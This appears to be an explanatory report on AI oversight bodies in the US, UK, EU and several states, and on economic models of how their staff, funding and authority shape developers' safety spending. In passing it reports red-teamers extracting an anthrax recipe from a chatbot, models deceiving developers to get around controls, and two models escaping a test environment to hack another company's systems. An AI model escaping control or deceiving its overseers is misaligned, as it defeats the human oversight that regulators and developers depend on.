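# How the capacity of AI oversight bodies affects developers' safety investment over time

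## Who oversees AI developers, and with what staff, money and legal power?

AI oversight bodies are public organisations that test, monitor or regulate the companies developing artificial intelligence. Most are only a few years old. Britain announced its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023, the United States has a smaller counterpart, and Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The European Union went further by giving the AI Office, part of the European Commission, legal power over the companies. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws.

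AI oversight bodies are most concerned with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, of which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the best known. The bodies differ widely in what they can do, and it is an open question whether those differences change how much a developer spends on preventing harm. There is little direct evidence, partly because the strongest legal powers date only from 2026.

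"Oversight body" here includes bodies that cannot compel anyone, such as a government laboratory that tests models by invitation. A body's institutional capacity is what it can actually do, given its staff, funding, legal authority, access to information and independence. Authority means only the legal power to demand information, order changes, block a release or impose a penalty. Several of the bodies below are strong in some components of capacity and weak in others.

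Safety investment means the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer uses to prevent harm from its models. Time counts because a company that delays a finished model by a month for more testing gives up a month of sales, even if it hires nobody new.

### Why a developer may spend too little

The basic case for oversight is that AI developers' decisions can impose costs on people who had no part in making them, which economists call externalities. If an AI model helps someone attack a power grid, the grid's customers bear most of the loss. The developer pays for some of it through lawsuits or lost business, but probably not all, because victims may be unable to prove what the model contributed and a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

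Suppose a developer spends *s* on safety. Let *p(s)* be the chance of a serious accident at that level of spending, *H* the total harm, and *a* the share of the harm that the developer itself ends up bearing. Its expected cost is then

*s + a × p(s) × H*

and it will keep spending until one more dollar of *s* cuts the second term by exactly one dollar. For society as a whole the sum to minimise is *s + p(s) × H*, without the *a*. If *a* is below one, and each extra dollar buys a little less safety than the last, the developer stops too early.

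In a made-up example, an accident would do $1 billion of damage, about the threshold for a catastrophe in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. Another round of testing would cost $5 million and lower the chance of that accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. Expected harm would fall by $10 million, so the testing is worth doing. But a developer that would have to pay only a fifth of the damage would expect to save just $2 million, so it would skip the test if it counted only its own costs.

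That last condition matters a great deal, because founders and staff may care about strangers, and customers or investors may punish a careless company. So the model gives the direction of the effect but not the size of the shortfall in practice. It does show that an oversight body could make a difference in two ways. It could make the developer pay for a larger share of the harm, which requires authority, or it could find dangers that the developer missed or would rather not look for, which requires technical staff and access to the AI models.

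### Bodies that only test

The main US federal office for frontier AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Commerce Department. Until autumn 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so most sources use the older abbreviation.

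CAISI's staff test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the developers. They also evaluate foreign models and, at least on paper, coordinate other federal agencies' work on AI risk. None of this work is based on statute. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, rates the center's technical talent among the strongest in Washington but notes that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it. Safety is also not clearly the center's first concern. In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for it: adoption of AI across the US economy, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. Testing models for dangers to the public fits under secure deployment, but the list does not mention it by name.

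The US government can stop a release, but not through CAISSI. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISSI seems to have run tests a few days earlier, but according to Transformer the results had little influence on the decision.

The center's budget is reported as either up to $10 million or about $15 million, and both figures are right. In the fiscal 2026 budget, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including at least $55 million for AI research and measurement. Of that, "up to $10,000,000" is for the center, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. U.S. House members (2026) cite the same amounts in a letter urging full funding for the coming year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* adds that the center also got $10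 million in each of the two previous years. Transformer's figure of about $15 million includes half of a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, which the center is spreading over two years.

Staff numbers are less certain. According to Transformer, the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which implies that CAISI has about 30 to 40 people at most. That number may have fallen since, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) mentions departures. It also mentions an acting director, a halt to published research and a new informal line of reporting to the White House.

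The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a larger body of the same kind. It is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Its researchers test leading models before release and work with the companies on fixes. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which the testers act as attackers. The New York Times watched one team get a chatbot to produce a recipe for anthrax by sending it thousands of automated prompts, and reported that the same team had recently broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

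The institute shares its findings with the developer. According to the head of the red team, the developer usually tries to fix the fault and reports back. No law requires it to do so, or to hand over the model in the first place. The institute's researchers also receive no information about how developers train their top models, so they examine the finished product from outside. They share much of their work only with certain agencies and companies, which limits how much embarrassment a bad result can cause.

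Sources differ on how many people the institute employs. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in May 2026. ZDNet Korea, citing a British government document in 2025, reported 130 at the end of 2024, including 60 researchers. The counts may cover different groups, or the institute may have shrunk, so the sources support only a range of 100 to 130.

The institute's annual budget is about £66 million, according to ZDNet Korea's report and Mint's *AI oversight*. Larger figures in the press cover several years. The £240 million that Mint says the institute received in 2025 would last a little over three and a half years at the current rate, and The New York Times' £360 million is the government's total backing. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, without saying over how many years. Spread over three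 years, it would raise the annual budget by about 60 percent. The same Budget set aside £40 million for a separate National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

These figures also explain why Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at "almost six times" CAISI's, while the Associated Press puts CAISI's at "one-eighth" of UK AISI's. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate UK AISI's £66 million is about $88 million. That is 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million including the loan and 8.8 times its $10 million appropriation alone, slightly above the Associated Press' ratio.

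### The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. All providers of these models must keep technical documentation and supply it to the authorities and to companies that build on the models. Providers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. These duties took effect in August 2025.

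The EU's AI Act places more obligations on providers of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the "systemic risks" these providers must address: models escaping human control, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear material. Article 55 of the act requires them to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents, and to secure the models against theft.

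A provider can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed and Meta has not. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other providers to expect more requests for information.

Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to enforce all this. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out its powers as a sequence of steps, each harsher than the last:

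1. Under Article 91 the office can demand documents and information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The first requests went out in late August.
2. If the answers are not enough, or if the act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts raises an alert about a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it. It can require access to the model, including the source code.
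3. Article 93 covers orders. The office can tell a provider to comply or to reduce a risk, and in the extreme case to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the EU market.

Before the second and third steps, the office may open what the act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their conduct.

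The fines can reach 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the same ceiling. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph mentions a lower ceiling of 1 percent or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 of the act lists those refusals with the other breaches under the 3 percent limit, so the higher ceiling is probably correct.

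The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the AI Office also supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and that fines for practices the act bans outright, such as manipulative techniques that cause harm, can reach €35 million or 7 percent of turnover. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

The number of people who exercise these powers is less clear than it should be. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the AI Office employs more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit responsible for evaluating models at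 36 people. Three days later, the Associated Press reported an additional 38 people to monitor AI companies.

The 36 and the "over 40" most likely describe the same unit on different dates or under different counting rules. The Associated Press describes the 38 as part of an expansion of the whole office, so adding them to the 36 would probably overstate the unit's size. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) had already reported a plan to hire 53 people for wider duties, including running a regulatory sandbox (a supervised setting in which companies can try out new systems), and some of the 38 will probably do that work. A safe reading is that about 40 people now handle the most dangerous models, in an office expected to grow to around 180. Pour Demain, a think tank whose report Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise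 general-purpose models alone.

Pour Demain also judged the office's projected budget too small for the enforcement work ahead. Not everyone in the office works on enforcement, as the European Commission lists units for robotics, innovation policy and AI in health within it.

### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own approach to catastrophic risk. The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be.

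The law covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, together with its affiliates. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must take one of three forms: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

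A large developer's published framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It publishes a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. It may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes if it describes what it removed and why.

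All frontier developers, whatever their size, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The narrow definition covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control only if they result in death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its own developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Stan reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. As far as is known, nobody was hurt, so any duty to report the incident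 would seem to depend entirely on the deception clause.

The act also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage such incidents. They can sue over retaliation, which is the only private lawsuit the act allows (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The state's Attorney General enforces everything else and can ask a court for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A developer can be penalized if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement about risk or compliance, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework.

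That penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a start-up with a huge model and little revenue has duties under the act but faces no fine under it. Each company also writes its own framework, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments it could be fined for breaking. The act doesn't give the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services power to test a model, order a change or delay a release, and it doesn't set up a technical unit to judge whether a framework is adequate.

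New York and Illinois have built on the same base. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) says all three laws require developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents to the state. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, writes that the laws appear to be deliberately coordinated. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adds an oversight office. The Illinois law, SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, adds an independent audit of each developer's safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction requires. The audit may prove the most useful of the additions because it lets someone other than the developer check whether the published account is true.

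The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the general approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That seems fair, but transparency changes a company's behaviour only if somebody reads the documents, understands them, and can act against the company over what they find.

### How the bodies compare

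The table gives the position in late 2026. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Body | Staff | Annual funding | What it may do | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISSI (United States) | 30 to 40 at most, by inference | $10m appropriated; about $15m with a loan | Test models that developers agree to share | None |
| UK AISI | 100 to 130 | About £66m ($88m), before the extra £120m | Test models that developers agree to share; advise government | None |
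| EU AI Office | Over 140, about 40 of them on AI safety; 38 more announced | — | Demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, withdraw a model from the market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m; 7% or €35m for banned practices |
| California: Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services | None set by the act | None set by the act | Receive risk summaries and incident reports; sue | $1m per violation |
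| New York: oversight office under the RAISE Act | — | — | Receive safety documents and incident reports | — |
| Illinois: state authorities under SB 315 | — | — | Receive safety documents and incident reports; require an independent audit | — |

These sums are tiny compared with developers' own budgets. The New York Times contrasts global investment in AI safety with the "vast sums" spent on building and selling the technology. CAISSI's appropriation equals 2 percent of the annual revenue threshold California uses to classify a frontier developer as large.

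The gap is clearest in hiring. UK AISI can pay staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and many of its researchers turned down or left multimillion-dollar packages to work there. FedScoop reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that CAISI has the same difficulty hiring and that he hopes to attract experts for limited "tours of duty". Relying on people to take a pay cut can work while enough of them are willing, but it makes a body's technical strength depend on a few dozen people, any of whom could earn far more at a company they test.

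Well-funded oversight bodies do not necessarily have much legal authority. UK AISI probably has the most experienced testers of any government, but it cannot compel a developer to do anything. California's Attorney General can sue a developer but has no right under SB 53 to examine a model. Only the AI Office has both technical staff and the power to demand access and punish a refusal, and its safety unit is less than half the size of UK AISI.

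The penalties differ even more than the budgets. Christoph calculates that 3 percent of turnover at Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. A single violation of SB 53 would cost Alphabet at most $1 million, several thousand times less. Even for a developer just over the $500 million line, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The California total could grow if a court counted many violations in one episode, and the act does not say how to count them. These are all maximums, and a developer deciding how much to spend on safety will discount them by the chance that anyone finds the breach and acts on it.

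## How could a stronger oversight body make a developer spend more on safety?

The usual answer comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published 1968) argued that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money elsewhere. A higher chance of conviction or a heavier punishment lowers that expected gain. Becker modelled the number of offences, from theft to tax evasion, rather than a company's safety budget, but his reasoning adapts easily to a developer.

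### The deterrence formula

Suppose a developer spends *s* on safety, and *v(s)* is the chance that it breaches a safety rule at that level of spending. A breach costs the developer *L* whatever the authorities do, through lost customers, lawsuits and repairs. With probability *p*, an oversight body finds the breach and acts on it, and the developer then also pays a sanction *F*. (The letters differ from those in the earlier accident model, where *p* stood for the chance of an accident.) The developer picks *s* to minimise

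*s + (pF + L) × v(s)*

The product *pF* is the expected penalty. To get numbers out of this, *v* needs a shape, and a convenient one is *v(s) = exp(−s/a)*. The chance of a breach then starts at 100 percent with no spending and halves with every further 0.69*a* that the developer spends. Applying the same stopping rule as in the accident model gives

*s\* = a × ln((pF + L)/a)*

as long as *pF + L* is larger than *a*. If it is smaller, the developer spends nothing.

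The table gives the developer's best level of spending for *a* = 50 and *L* = 200, all in millions of dollars. At these values, each extra $35 million spent halves the chance of a breach.

| Sanction *F* | Spending if *p* = 0.05 | Spending if *p* = 0.5 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 69 | 69 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 71 | 80 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 132 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 132 | 232 | 100 |

The sanction in the first row is comparable to the maximum penalty under California's SB 53. The EU's ceiling of 3 percent of turnover is about $1 billion for a company with $33 billion in turnover, and for Alphabet it is close to the sanction in the last row.

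An oversight body needs both staff and authority to raise a developer's safety spending by much. With a $1 million sanction, making detection ten times as likely adds about $110,000 to a safety budget of $69 million. With a $1 billion sanction, the same improvement adds $51 million and cuts the chance of a breach from 20 percent to 7 percent. If the body never imposes the $1 billion sanction, spending stays at $69 million.

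All these inputs are invented, and the result is most sensitive to *L*. If a breach would already cost the developer $5 billion in lost business, raising *p* from 0.05 to 0.5 with a $1 billion sanction adds only about $4 million to its safety spending. A strong oversight body therefore makes the most difference to developers that would otherwise lose little from a breach.

Becker also concluded that if offenders care only about the expected penalty, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and impose very large fines, because detection is expensive, mostly in wages, while a fine only moves money from one party to another. This should appeal to governments with small oversight bodies. In the table, a $10 billion sanction at *p* = 0.05 produces the same spending as a $1 billion sanction at *p* = 0.5. However, Becker noted that in American data on seven serious crimes, the chance of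 conviction usually had a larger effect than the size of the punishment.

### What staff, funding and access do to detection

The detection probability, *p*, is itself the product of the chances that a body examines the right conduct, recognises a breach when it sees one, and acts on it. If it examines half of the relevant conduct, recognises 40 percent of the breaches there and acts on half of those, *p* is only 0.1. Hiring enough people to examine everything would raise *p* only to 0.2, because the other two factors would stay the same.

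The number of staff mostly affects how much an oversight body can examine, and their skill affects which problems they recognise. The body needs money to hire enough skilled staff, to buy computing power for tests, and to pay lawyers who can turn findings into sanctions against companies with much larger legal teams.

An oversight body's access limits what its experts can find, however many it hires. UK AISI's testers see only the finished model, so they would probably miss a breach during training. Legal authority therefore enters the formula twice, because it sets *F* and also raises *p* by forcing developers to grant access. The EU can fine developers that refuse to hand over information, so a developer there risks a fine if it withholds information to hide a breach.

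Economic models of AI safety often leave out differences in capacity between real oversight bodies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), for example, assumes perfect enforcement and sufficiently large fines when it analyses how profit-seeking companies respond to regulation. These assumptions are reasonable for comparing rules.

### When the inspector also chooses

Becker's formula treats the risk of detection as fixed. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, objected that police officers react to what people do. They patrol where drivers speed and prefer to do something else where nobody does. A larger penalty has a completely different effect when the model includes the inspector's choices.

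In the inspection game, a developer chooses whether to comply with a rule or breach it, and an oversight body chooses whether to inspect. The developer gains *G* from a breach, perhaps by bringing a release forward, but loses *F* if the body inspects. An inspection costs the body *k*, and catching a breach is worth *r* to it. If *F* is larger than *G* and *r* is larger than *k*, no fixed pair of choices can last. When the body always inspects, the developer complies, so the body stops inspecting. The developer then breaches, and the body starts inspecting again.

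The only equilibrium is one in which both sides act at random, each with just the frequency that leaves the other indifferent. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, set out the algebra:

- The developer is indifferent when its gain equals the expected penalty, so the body inspects with probability *G/F*.
- The body is indifferent when its expected reward equals the cost of inspecting, so the developer breaches with probability *k/r*.

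The penalty does not appear in the second expression, so raising it does not change the long-run breach rate. Suppose a breach earns the developer $50 million, an inspection costs $2 million and catching a breach is worth $10 million to the body. Raising the penalty from $200 million to $1 billion cuts the inspection rate from 25 percent to 5 percent, but the developer still breaches the rule 20 percent of the time. The larger fine deters breaches at first. Inspections then find too few breaches to justify their cost, so the body moves its staff to other work and breaches gradually return to their earlier rate.

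Tsebelis applied the argument to regulated industries and concluded that the way to reduce violations is to change the monitoring agency's payoffs. For AI, this is a strong argument for capacity. Better access and more skilled testers lower the cost of each inspection, *k*. In the example, reducing *k* from $2 million to $1 million cuts the breach rate from 20 percent to 10 percent. Giving the body more credit for what it catches also reduces breaches. These changes work only if the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. A developer that can earn $50 million by breaking a rule with a $1 million fine will break it whether or not anyone inspects.

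Real people are less strategic than the theory requires. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people play a version in which some could steal from each other and others could pay to inspect them. With their payoffs, the theory predicted that a higher penalty would cut inspections from 83 percent to 20 percent and leave theft at 50 percent. Instead, both fell, and theft fell more. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015) reports a later experiment with 200 people, in which inspectors received larger rewards for catching thieves. Theft went down, as Tsebelis would expect, but inspections also went up, which the pure theory rules out.

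Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, found something different again. Their 675 participants played in groups of three, in which one person could take money meant for charity and another paid for a chance of detection between 25 and 85 percent. When a person had chosen the sanction, instead of a random draw, enforcers monitored more at higher sanctions. But the potential takers, who saw only the sanction, did not guess that detection was any likelier. Bigger fines brought more monitoring without bringing more fear of it. (How developers estimate *p* from a body's past conduct is a question of its own.)

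These experiments were one-off games or short series played for small sums. A frontier developer has lawyers to predict what a regulator will do, so it may behave more like the calculating player in the theory than a student in a laboratory does. A larger penalty probably deters somewhat, but less than Becker's formula implies if the oversight body relaxes its oversight in response.

A body can also escape the paradox by committing in advance to how it will inspect. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studied an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period. If the inspector binds itself to a random schedule, the inspected party obeys the law as long as any visits remain. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, proved that when an auditor announces its audit probabilities first, higher penalties and cheaper audits can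 only help.

For an AI oversight body, this kind of commitment could be a legal duty to test every new frontier model, or a fixed share of new models chosen at random. The body would need a protected budget because it would have to keep testing even after a long run of clean results.

*Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) offers another solution, which relies on chance. In its model, successful strategies spread through a finite population, and random fluctuations can eliminate offending altogether. High penalties make that more likely, while intermediate penalties work less well than either high or light ones. When inspectors are extremely rare, the outcome depends on how common offending was at the start, not on the size of the penalty. Frontier AI has dozens of officials and only a handful of developers, so this last result probably doesn't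 apply well to it.

### Rules that bind every rival

A developer also has to consider its competitors, because safety work takes time and could let them get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of this problem. The model doesn't include a regulator, but it shows what one would have to change to make developers spend more on safety.

In the model, *n* teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and picks a safety level *s*, which is a share between 0 and 1 rather than a sum of money. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. Disaster is worth 0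 to everyone.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s × e*. Against that, it has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The two effects balance at

*s = μ/(en)*

or at full safety if that expression is above 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. With five teams and half the enmity, the level is 0.4.

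The added risk gives no team an advantage, because all five cut safety equally. Each still wins one time in five, as it would if all had stayed fully safe, but its expected payoff is 0.04 instead of 0.2. Every team would gain from a rule that bound them all, though none would follow it alone. An overseer that can enforce such a rule removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful, and it could do so even if every developer already wanted to be safe.

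But the rule has to reach everyone. Suppose an overseer holds four of the five teams to full safety and cannot touch the fifth. Solving the same model for that case, the free team does best with a safety level of about 0.6 and wins about 59 percent of the time, while each careful team's chance drops from 20 percent to about 10. The overall risk of disaster still falls, from 80 percent to about 23, so partial coverage helps a lot here. The cost falls on the regulated teams, which gives them a good reason to fight the rule. (In some other models a safety floor actually lowers safety, which is a separate problem.)

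The EU has an advantage in this respect. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that its powers apply to any company offering a general-purpose model there, wherever the company is based. American and Chinese rivals therefore face the same duties in that market. A developer can still avoid these duties by staying out of Europe, but the more business it expects to do there, the more it would lose.

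Experimental evidence gives some support to the idea that rivals matter more than individual risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised a player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. Raising the maximum chance from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. However, a rival's unsafe move in the previous round raised the odds of an unsafe choice by roughly 80 percent in the fullest regression, and players who had fallen behind also took more risks.

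The finding about rivals came from an exploratory analysis after the researchers' planned hypotheses had failed, and a setback in a game is not quite the same as a fine. Still, the finding suggests that raising the expected penalty for one developer may increase its safety spending less than assuring it that competitors face the same rule.

More recent theory is less pessimistic about racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research advances independently at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if that risk is low, but hold back even without a regulator if it is high, because each has too much to lose. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can sustain itself.

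An oversight body could encourage restraint in two ways. It could do safety research, as UK AISI does, because faster progress in that research widens the range of conditions in which firms can pace themselves. It could also verify what developers have built internally. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can build up a secret lead before its rival can respond, and verification would reduce the temptation to do so.

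Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, letting two teams see each other's capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent, again with *μ* and *e* at 1. The results differ mostly because these teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close just leads them to cut safety further. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and react throughout the race. AI companies release models every few months, which looks much more like Fudenberg and Koh's model. Regulators may still have reason to withhold some of what they learn, since a rival that discovers it is behind may speed up.

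### Help without a penalty

A body with no power to punish can still change what a developer spends, because developers don't know exactly how dangerous their models are. With no sanction, the deterrence formula counts only the developer's own loss of $200 million. A developer that knows the true chance of a breach spends $69 million. One that believes the chance is half what it really is at every level of spending spends only $35 million. A tester who proves that belief wrong would therefore nearly double the developer's spending.

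This is roughly how UK AISI works. It says developers usually try to fix the flaws it shows them, but they could easily staff the fixes by moving people from other safety work, so total spending might not change.

Oversight bodies can also give developers tests that they lack. Testing for some dangers requires knowledge that governments hold and companies mostly do not, for example about biological weapons or the methods of hostile states. Better tests make each dollar of safety spending more effective, which in the formula means a smaller *a*. This can reduce spending while improving safety, so spending is an imperfect measure of safety. With *pF + L* at $250 million, lowering *a* from 50 to 40 cuts the best level of spending from $80 million to $73 million, but the chance of a breach also falls, from 20 percent to 16 percent. For a developer with only $100 million at stake, the same tests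 would raise spending slightly, from $35 million to $37 million, because each dollar buys more safety.

Governments can also pay developers directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, but the regulator has to fund the subsidies.

This kind of help only works if the developer has its own reason to care about what the testers find. If *L* is tiny and there is no sanction, better information won't change what the developer spends on safety. The help also depends on trust, because a developer may share less with a body that can fine it for what it discloses. Separating testers from enforcers would make developers less afraid to share, but it would also keep the most useful evidence from the people who impose penalties.

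### Where deterrence fails

Raising a fine beyond what a company can pay gives it no further reason to spend on safety. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. The legal economist Steven Shavell has argued that such a firm will ignore any liability beyond what it owns, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies his point to AI start-ups. In the earlier example, a $10 billion sanction with a 5 percent chance of detection led to $132 million of safety spending. A developer with only $2 billion to lose would treat it as a $2 billion sanction and spend about $90 million.

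*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that, for companies with considerable assets, this limit matters only in large catastrophes. Those are the cases that frontier AI laws are written for. If an accident would bankrupt the developer anyway, the threat of a fine adds no deterrent, because the developer would have no money left to pay it. The limit also undermines Becker's cheap approach of imposing rare but enormous fines. Once *F* reaches the most that a company can pay, an oversight body can raise the expected penalty only by raising *p*, which requires more staff and better access.

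Compulsory insurance is a partial remedy. It doesn't put more of the developer's assets at risk, but an insurer that prices the danger correctly will charge a careless company more each year, so the company pays for part of the expected harm in advance. The insurance has to be compulsory because a firm has no reason to insure against losses it would never pay. Setting the premium also requires someone to judge how dangerous a model is, and insurers have very little data on losses from AI catastrophes.

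The other option is to act before harm occurs. An order to delay or withdraw a dangerous model works equally well against rich and poor companies, provided they obey it. The EU AI Office has the power to issue such orders, but can use it well only if its staff recognise the danger in time.

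## Can weak oversight be worse than none?

In theory, weak oversight can be worse than none. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, prove that a safety standard can leave a product less safe than no standard at all. By "weak" they mean a low standard, which is importantly different from a body with few staff or little authority.

### How a low standard backfires

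Most AI products pass through more than one company. A general developer trains a model, and a specialist adapts it to a particular use. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer gives the example of a company whose software summarises doctors' notes.

The model treats safety as a single number. The general developer brings it to *b₀* at a cost of *c₀b₀²*, and the specialist then raises it to *b₁* at a cost of *c₁(b₁ − b₀)²*, so each further step costs more than the last. Safer products sell better, which makes revenue *r × b₁*. The general developer gets a share *d* of it and the specialist gets the rest. Their profits are:

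- General developer: *d × r × b₁ − c₀b₀²*
- Specialist: *(1 − d) × r × b₁ − c₁(b₁ − b₀)²*

Suppose *d* is 0.5, *r* is 2 and both cost factors are 1, so that each company's revenue is *b₁*. The specialist moves last. An extra unit of safety earns it 1 and costs it 2(*b₁ − b₀*), so it stops after adding 0.5. The general developer foresees this and, by the same calculation, chooses a *b₀* of 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each company earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

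Now a regulator requires the specialist, and nobody else, to reach 0.8, which is below the product's current safety of 1.0. If the general developer invests nothing, the specialist will still meet the requirement alone, because it earns 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16, which is better than leaving the market. The general developer then earns 0.8 without investing, which is more than 0.75. It therefore invests nothing, and final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.8.

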